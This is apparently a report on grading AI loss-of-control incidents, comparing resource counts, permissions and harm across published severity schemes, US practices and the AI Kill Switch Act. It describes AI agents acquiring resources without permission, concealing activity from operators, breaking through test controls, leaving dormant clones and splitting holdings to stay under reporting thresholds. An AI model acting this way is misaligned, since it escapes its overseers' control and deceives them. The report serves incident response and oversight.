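Permissions are easier to check than resources, because an operator can read them from its settings before any incident, without tracing wallets or hunting for hidden servers. In the PocketOS case, the agent had a token that could delete the production database but no unsanctioned resources, so its permissions were the better warning. Resources were the better warning in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated. If resources predict harm no better than permissions across many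 incidents, graders could save a lot of work by checking permissions instead.

### How many incidents it would take

With few incidents, even a strong correlation can be a coincidence. The table shows how high a rank correlation must be to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero less than one time in twenty.

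| Number of incidents | Rank correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | about 0.65 |
| 20 | about 0.45 |
| 30 | about 0.36 |
| 100 | about 0.20 |

If the true correlation between resources held and harm were 0.5, the grade would be quite useful, but a study of ten incidents would find a significant correlation only about three times in ten. A study of 30 incidents would find one about four times in five. Finding no significant correlation in ten incidents would therefore be very weak evidence against the grade.

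Showing that resources predict harm better than permissions do takes far more data than showing that resources predict harm at all. If the true correlation with harm were 0.6 for resources and 0.5 for permissions, researchers would probably need a few hundred incidents to detect the difference, depending on how often the two predictions agree.

Far too few incidents have been graded to show whether resources held predict harm. Four incidents have levels, three at level 1 and one at level 2. The level 2 incident did the most harm, but there would be a one in four chance of that even if level and harm were unrelated. The incidents also aren't really independent, because three of the four came from hacking tests in the spring and summer of 2026, and two of those three involved the same model, Mythos 5.

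### Early containment hides harm

The recorded harm from an incident excludes whatever responders prevented, so it depends partly on how fast they acted. On the first day of the WannaCry outbreak, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address he had found in the worm's code. The address turned out to be an off switch, and copies of the worm that could reach it stopped spreading. If he had registered it later, the same worm would have infected more machines and cost more.

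An AI agent with fewer resources could do more harm than one with more if it takes longer to contain. For example, an agent that holds 200 machines and does $10,000 of damage a day would do $2,500 of damage if responders stopped it after six hours. An agent that holds one machine and does $500 of damage a day would do $45,000 of damage if nobody noticed it for 90 days. The agent with one machine would do 18 times as much total damage despite doing one-twentieth as much per day.

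Acting on the grade makes it even harder to tell whether the grade predicts harm. If the security team responds to level 3 incidents immediately but leaves level 1 incidents until Monday, level 3 incidents will tend to end early. The better the grade identifies dangerous incidents, the less harm those incidents may do, and the less accurate the grade will appear. Medical risk scores have the same problem, because patients with high scores get more attention and some survive as a result.

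Researchers can partly correct for differences in how long incidents last by recording when each one began and ended and comparing harm per day, or by comparing only incidents of similar length. Neither method works well for harm that arrives all at once. Ransomware attackers often spend weeks inside a network before they encrypt everything in an hour. An intrusion that responders ended the day before the encryption would show almost no harm per day.

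Delaying the response to some incidents at random would be the cleanest statistical solution, but nobody should do it. The next best is to let agents run to the end on isolated networks, as Guan and colleagues did with their AI worm on 33 machines. This shows how far a system gets when nobody stops it, but the victims are artificial and the researchers have to assign a value to the losses themselves.

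### What incident databases could supply

METR's catalogue has 44 cases, which would be enough to detect a moderate correlation, but it scores agents on overreach and deception, not on resources. Someone could add a resource level to each case now, but the grader would often know the outcome and find it hard to ignore. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count of 11.3 incidents a day would provide about 340 in a month. That would be more than enough if the public reports contained the necessary details, but judging by the incidents already graded, many of them wouldn't.

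The bigger problem is that incidents usually become public, and so get into a database, because they caused harm or because the agent did something spectacular. An agent that quietly opened one account and never used it may not appear in the database at all.

Suppose there are 100 incidents. Half involve large holdings, half involve serious harm, and the two are unrelated, so there are 25 incidents of each combination. Suppose the 25 with small holdings and little harm go unreported. In the remaining 75, all 25 agents with small holdings did serious harm, but only 25 of the 50 with large holdings did. Anyone using a database of the reported incidents would conclude that large holdings make serious harm half as likely. A database that included only harmful incidents would be even less useful, because it would contain no agents that had large holdings and did no harm.

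The best source of data is a complete search of a company's own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins at three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed them. Public reporting tends to miss break-ins that go unnoticed. At three incidents per review, counting each organisation once, it would take about ten such reviews to collect 30. The incidents would all come from tests, which may not resemble ordinary use.

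For each incident, a database would need:

- the agent's permissions before the incident
- its holdings at a fixed time after detection, and at their peak
- when the incident began, when somebody noticed it and when the agent lost its last resource
- the harm at the time of grading and six months later, with its cost

Companies already have much of this information. Cost is the main thing missing from the graded incidents. None of the companies involved published a total in dollars, including OpenAI, which had to rebuild parts of its internal systems after its agents took over a cluster there. OpenAI could presumably work out how many hours its staff spent on the rebuilding.

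## Using resources together with other measures of severity

Nobody has yet shown that the resources a system holds predict harm, so for now it is safer to use a resource level as one input to a grade than as the whole grade. Several groups have published ways of grading loss of control that could include resources as an input. A hypothetical incident makes these methods easier to compare.

A retailer uses an agent to look for bugs on its website. Without being asked, the agent also finds bugs in other companies' software and reports them to public reward programmes through an account it opened under a false name. It uses the rewards to rent 40 accelerators from four hosting companies and runs a copy of an open-weight model on each. At $2 an hour per accelerator, the rent is $1,920 a day. The agent earns $4,500 a day, far more than any agent has earned from legitimate business in tests, so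 after ten weeks it has saved about $180,000.

The agent doesn't tell the retailer about any of this, and the retailer finds out only when a hosting company phones about an invoice. The investigation costs $20,000 in staff time. Nobody else has lost anything, and the companies that paid for the reports have fewer bugs. On the illustrative scale of self-sufficiency, the agent is at resource level 3 because its income covers its running costs.

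### How three published schemes would grade the agent

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) treats unauthorised resource acquisition as one of seven indicators of loss of control. The others are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. IST's idea of a resource is broad and includes restricted services, elevated permissions, people the agent recruits to help it, and data it copies out to establish a lasting presence. A tally of money, compute, accounts and running copies would miss the people an agent recruits.

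IST's warning levels run from 0 to 5:

- **Level 0**: normal operation, with no indicators.
- **Level 1**: indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2**: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3**: multiple incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4**: incidents are widespread, three or more indicators coincide in one case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm occurs.
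- **Level 5**: control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work, and there is harm at scale.

None of these descriptions mentions an amount, so an agent with one rented server could score the same as an agent with 40,000. The retailer's agent would be at Level 2 if it's an isolated case. But it has acquired resources, deceived its operator by omission and covertly pursued its own project, which are arguably three indicators. Having three indicators in one case is a feature of Level 4, but it's unclear from IST's summary whether one such feature is enough to put a case at that level.

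Where the behaviour happens also matters a great deal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production machines during a test that was hardly controlled. A literal reader could still put them at Level 1 because they were taking a test. That would be a silly result, but a company might find it attractive.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in real deployments as well as in research. By IST's own descriptions of the levels, this rules out Levels 0 and 1 for the world as a whole. The levels seem better suited to describing the general situation than to ranking one company's incidents. Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the framework, explains in IST's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* that the levels should help policymakers decide when to pause, take stock and intervene.

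Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research plotted 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this they derived three degrees of loss of control. The mildest, a Deviation, stays below the economic threshold for a national-level event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible.

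Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both axes, on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, and they warn that the boundaries aren't exact. The retailer's agent has had an economic impact of $20,000, so it would be a Deviation near the bottom of both axes. Measuring persistence by money leaves out the spread of the copies over four hosts, which makes them harder to remove. Stix and colleagues consider resources at an earlier stage, the "state of vulnerability" that precedes loss of control, so a large idle holding would be a warning sign but wouldn't raise the degree. All the real incidents graded so far would presumably be Deviations, which makes the scheme a poor way to rank them.

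The difficulty of regaining control is the starting point for Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He considers only catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". If recovery is impossible, a response plan is no use, and the only hope is to have made infrastructure more resilient beforehand. He divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, where a system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, such as many systems interacting faster than people can supervise them. There are three classes of severity, each with its own responses:

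| Class | Response to an adversarial system | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | closer monitoring, targeted isolation, AI systems deployed as a countermeasure | automatic kill switches, sandboxing, human checkpoints |
| 1 | splitting or shutting down networks, denying compute, coordinated international action | emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on compute |
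| 2 | shutting down power and production, even with catastrophic side effects | shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

Four phone calls to hosting companies would probably be enough to shut down the retailer's agent, so it falls outside Gruetzemacher's scheme, or at most into Class 0. But an incident can qualify without having caused damage. If the same agent had 40,000 accelerators in 30 countries under false names, regaining control might well be extremely costly even before the agent had caused any losses. Of the three schemes, Gruetzemacher's can therefore make the most use of a resource count.

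He also points out that a contained adversarial system may have left dormant clones on other devices, so responders have to eliminate the threat before they relax containment. Otherwise, a clone could restart the incident. A dormant clone wouldn't appear in a count of running copies, so a grader using his scheme would also want to search for stored weights.

The division into adversarial and accidental cases requires responders to judge intent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out of its own criteria because responders can rarely establish it early on. OpenAI's agents are hard to classify because they knowingly broke through controls, but mainly to find out how a scorer worked. Responders could start with the automatic measures, which work whatever the motive, and debate intent afterwards.

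| Scheme | Levels | Inputs | The retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology | 0 to 5 | where and how widely indicators appear, concealment, harm | 2, or 4 if three indicators are enough |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, Bounded, Strict | severity and persistence, with economic impact as the proxy | Deviation |
| Gruetzemacher | Classes 0 to 2, if recovery is possible but extremely costly | difficulty of recovery, intent, severity | outside the scheme, or Class 0 |

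### Three ways to combine resources with harm

A grader who uses both resources and harm needs to grade them on comparable scales. For example, a harm grade of 0 could mean no harm, 1 costs limited to investigation and clean-up, 2 a serious loss to one organisation, 3 serious losses to many organisations, and 4 a national disaster. The retailer's agent gets 1 for harm and 3 for resources.

Suppose an agent is graded 3 for resources and 1 for harm. The simplest rule is to take the higher grade, which gives the agent a 3. A more cautious rule lets resources set a minimum that harm can raise. This minimum has to be lower than the resource grade, because otherwise the two rules would be the same. If it is one level lower, the agent gets a 2, since its harm grade is too low to raise the minimum. The remaining option is to report the two grades separately, as "resources 3, harm 1".

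| Incident | Resources | Harm | Higher of the two | Resources set a minimum | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's agent | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 and 1 |
| The PocketOS deletion | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 and 2 |
| The retailer's agent, if it later attacked many companies | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 and 3 |

Taking the higher grade risks overreaction. It ranks an agent that wasted some of one retailer's staff time above an agent that deleted a company's database. It also gives the first agent a 3 both before and after it attacks anyone, so the grade doesn't rise when people would most want it to.

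With a minimum, the grade rises from 2 to 3 when the agent attacks, but responders may treat the incident as an ordinary problem until then. The one-level discount is also arbitrary, and a company that wants fewer urgent alerts could increase it to two levels.

Reporting the two grades side by side loses no information, but the person on call still has to decide which incident to deal with first. Two people given the same grades may decide differently, and a press office will quote the less severe grade.

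Suppose a full response to a grade 3 incident costs $50,000, and an ordinary response to a grade 2 incident costs $5,000 but leaves the agent running for two more days. The full response costs $45,000 more, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack in those two days, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds $45,000. The chance has to be above 0.9 per cent for an attack that would do $5 million of damage, and above 9 per cent for one that would do $500,000.

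Nobody knows whether a real agent would fall above or below those figures. If such cases come up twice a year, always overreacting costs an extra $90,000 a year, which a big company can afford. If they came up every day, it would cost more than $16 million. Since no agent has reached level 3 yet, erring toward the higher grade in the first hours looks better than erring toward the lower one. Once responders have shut the copies down, urgency matters less, and the published record can include both grades.

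### What the US practices attach to severity

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA leave operators to write their own severity scores, which should cover near-misses as well as control incidents. They also advise operators to write a policy for responding to defined scenarios and to build the means to enforce it automatically. Crossing a resource threshold could be one of those scenarios. For example, a company's policy could be that if an agent tries to rent any machine outside the company's network, software blocks the payment and pages an engineer.

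NIST may publish an official severity score. It plans to update its main incident-response guide and is considering a separate part for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The plans came out of a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

The amount of resources an agent holds has little bearing on the first decision to shut it down. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures and monitors that break or are tampered with. According to the legal summary in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators then automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials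 that the agent accessed and rebuild whatever it compromised.

This order makes sense, because stopping a run takes seconds and counting an agent's holdings may take days. But the shutdown would stop the agent only on the retailer's own systems. The 40 copies would keep running, and the retailer has no password to revoke at any of the four hosting companies. An inventory of resources is most useful here, because the retailer can use it to find out whom to phone.

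The resource measure is useful again before a restart. The practices advise operators to check that their strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. In this case, a replay would show whether an alarm goes off when the system rents its first accelerator or only when it rents its fortieth.

The practices for notifying government start from existing law, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. The retailer's agent hasn't broken into anything, so that duty may not apply. After the mandatory reports, the agencies ask for voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses, sent to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. According to the National Law Review, these should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems the agent compromised. A list of the agent's holdings would fit well in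 such a report.

Voluntary reporting has been slow. According to Parnes, OpenAI told Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. At least one of these delays happened because the incident hadn't been detected, rather than because the company was withholding it.

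According to the National Law Review, these voluntary practices will probably become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. A retailer with no severity score could then have trouble showing in court that it had acted reasonably, although the agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A bill in the US House of Representatives would make some reporting compulsory. It comes from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to slow, restrict or shut down their own models, and would have to obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland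 Security.

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the department, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Covered incidents include:

- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- concealment of a capability from monitoring
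- a loss-of-control scenario, such as a system altering its own safety restrictions without authorisation or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of the triggers in these two accounts is an amount of money, compute or copies. Unauthorised access to weights comes closest, but it wouldn't apply here because the retailer's agent used an open-weight model that anyone can download. Anadolu Agency also lists pursuit of a goal the developer never intended, which might cover selling bug reports. If so, the incident would be reportable because of the agent's goal, and the 40 accelerators would make no difference.

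The duty to report also falls on the developer, but the retailer and the hosting companies have most of the evidence. Unless the retailer told the developer, there might be no report. The 15-day deadline is also long for an agent that reinvests its income. If the number of copies grew by 5 per cent a day, it would double before the deadline.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* ties the government's response to severity. The department would have to keep any order proportionate, starting with measures such as limiting access or computing power before moving to a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order, and officials would then check that it had. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident and the actions ordered. A resource count could help the department choose a proportionate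 measure, since reducing the computing power that a developer allocates to its model would not stop copies on machines the model has rented elsewhere.

According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsors want to preserve forensic records so that people learn from failures "instead of only hearing about them after the fact". Those records would help researchers test whether the resources a system holds predict harm, if they included those resources.

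### What is missing for loss of control

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten documented incidents. They concluded that even good triggers need agreed definitions and available data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, name loss of control as one of three areas where the definitions are weakest, along with large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. In all three, people understand less than in other areas about how incidents unfold and what harm they do.

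The lack of definitions matters because Gomez and colleagues want three kinds of event to trigger escalation before any harm has occurred: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the escape or theft of a model's weights; and loss of developer control. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

They think early escalation is justified when three conditions hold: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The retailer's agent meets the third condition, because the retailer, the developer and the hosting companies each see only a part. It may also meet the first. It doesn't clearly meet the second, because nobody knows how often an agent with 40 accelerators goes on to cause such harm, whereas doctors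 know what smallpox does.

Early escalation would be a change from California's SB 53, under which even the loss of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues studied SB 53 and the EU's AI Act and found only one trigger that clearly applies without confirmed harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. This trigger might not cover the retailer's agent either, because the agent deceived the retailer rather than its developer.

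In the only loss-of-control case among the ten incidents, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The incident met the criteria for an "alert", one step below full escalation. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or its model, which would make it hard to establish whether anyone had lost control of it.

Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible dimensions, none of which is a count of the resources the system holds. They made the feasibility of containment part of another criterion, and rejected economic impact as a separate one because it would exclude harms that aren't financial. A resource count could still help with the definition. "Loss of developer control" is hard to test at short notice, but an investigator can check whether at least one copy is running on a machine that neither the developer nor the operator can switch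 off. Gomez and Machado recommend preparing such measurable proxies for legal thresholds that are impractical to test under pressure.

Even with a better definition, graders would still lack the data. The hosting companies in the invented incident can see 40 rented accelerators and four paid invoices, but the AI system looks to them like a customer.

### Splitting holdings and splitting reports

When crossing a threshold has consequences, agents and companies have a reason to stay under it. Suppose an agent holds $1.08 million, just over the illustrative $1 million limit between levels 2 and 3 for money. If it splits the money across twelve wallets of $90,000 each, every balance looks well within level 2.

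To keep an agent from lowering its grade by splitting up its resources, graders can add up everything of one kind that a single agent or coordinated group directs. Investigators must then prove that the wallets belong together. A public ledger shows payments but not owners, so an investigator who guesses wrong may add a stranger's savings to the total. Splitting is partly self-defeating, though, because an agent that spreads its copies over more hosts and accounts needs more separate removals, which raises its grade for running copies.

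A company can also split the incident. The retailer could file four reports, one for each hosting company, with ten copies in each. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) prevents this for European financial firms by requiring them to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea and look for shared technical, capability or contextual causes within set periods.

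Choosing how broadly to define a cause is difficult. A cause as broad as "the agent wanted more compute" would combine hundreds of unrelated incidents, while one as narrow as "a flaw in version 4.2 of this login page" might separate incidents that belong together. To identify the same cause across several companies, developers need to share definitions, keep compatible records and agree to exchange data. Incidents with the same cause can also leave resources in the hands of different systems. The break-ins by Anthropic's models shared a cause, the misconfigured tests, but no single system held everything the models obtained. It seems best to group incidents by cause and add up resources by who controls them.

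DORA also sets several thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, disruption lasting over 24 hours, effects in at least two member states and a financial impact above €100,000. Several measures are harder to game than one, because anyone trying to keep a grade down has to stay under all of them. They also take longer to report.

### Developers who grade themselves

For most types of incident, the developer is the first to see the danger and has the least incentive to report it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reporting.

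A company can lower a resource grade without lying by interpreting generously what it had allowed. If the retailer decides that permission to use the internet and find bugs covered the whole business, the agent's level drops from 3 to 0. A company could also widen its agents' permissions in advance so that nothing they rent ever falls outside them, which would improve its incident statistics while making its agents more dangerous.

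To show which access an agent was allowed to have, operators could record the access they give it before it starts, then list that access next to the resource level after an incident. This is easy for an agent that tests one website. For a general assistant whose tasks change every few minutes, somebody would have to keep updating the record, and most people would soon stop.

Another approach fixes the definition of an incident before the model is released, so that the developer can't change it afterwards. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before public release. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would then be an incident. If a developer has claimed that its agents can't start machines outside the customer's network, an agent that rents a single accelerator elsewhere has caused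 an incident, whatever its level on the resource scale. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could demand information to investigate the cause.

Because the developer writes the claims and vague claims are hard to weaken, the agency would need staff who can send a vague case back. A 24-hour deadline is also too short for a reliable count, so the first report would have to give a range or leave the level blank.

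Records from the victim's side are an easier check. Parnes recommends that companies store logs of the systems an agent acts on out of the agent's reach, and treat the agent's own account as a claim, not as evidence. A developer's account should be treated the same way, and can be checked against records the developer can't edit, such as a hosting company's invoices. Under the US practices, people also verify the investigation's key facts, and a model from a different family cross-checks them.

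Full outside investigations are thorough but expensive. METR used about $400,000 of model credits on its part of the Hugging Face case. Parnes counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and thinks the true number is over 80. At METR's price, investigating 80 incidents would take $32 million in credits, though most are surely simpler.

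Auditors will therefore have to choose which incidents to investigate. If they investigate only those that developers put at level 2 or above, a developer can avoid investigation by putting everything at level 1, so auditors would also need to check some low grades at random. If they check one in ten of these and always recognise an understated grade, a developer that has understated five has a 41 per cent chance of being caught at least once, and one that has understated 20 has an 88 per cent chance.
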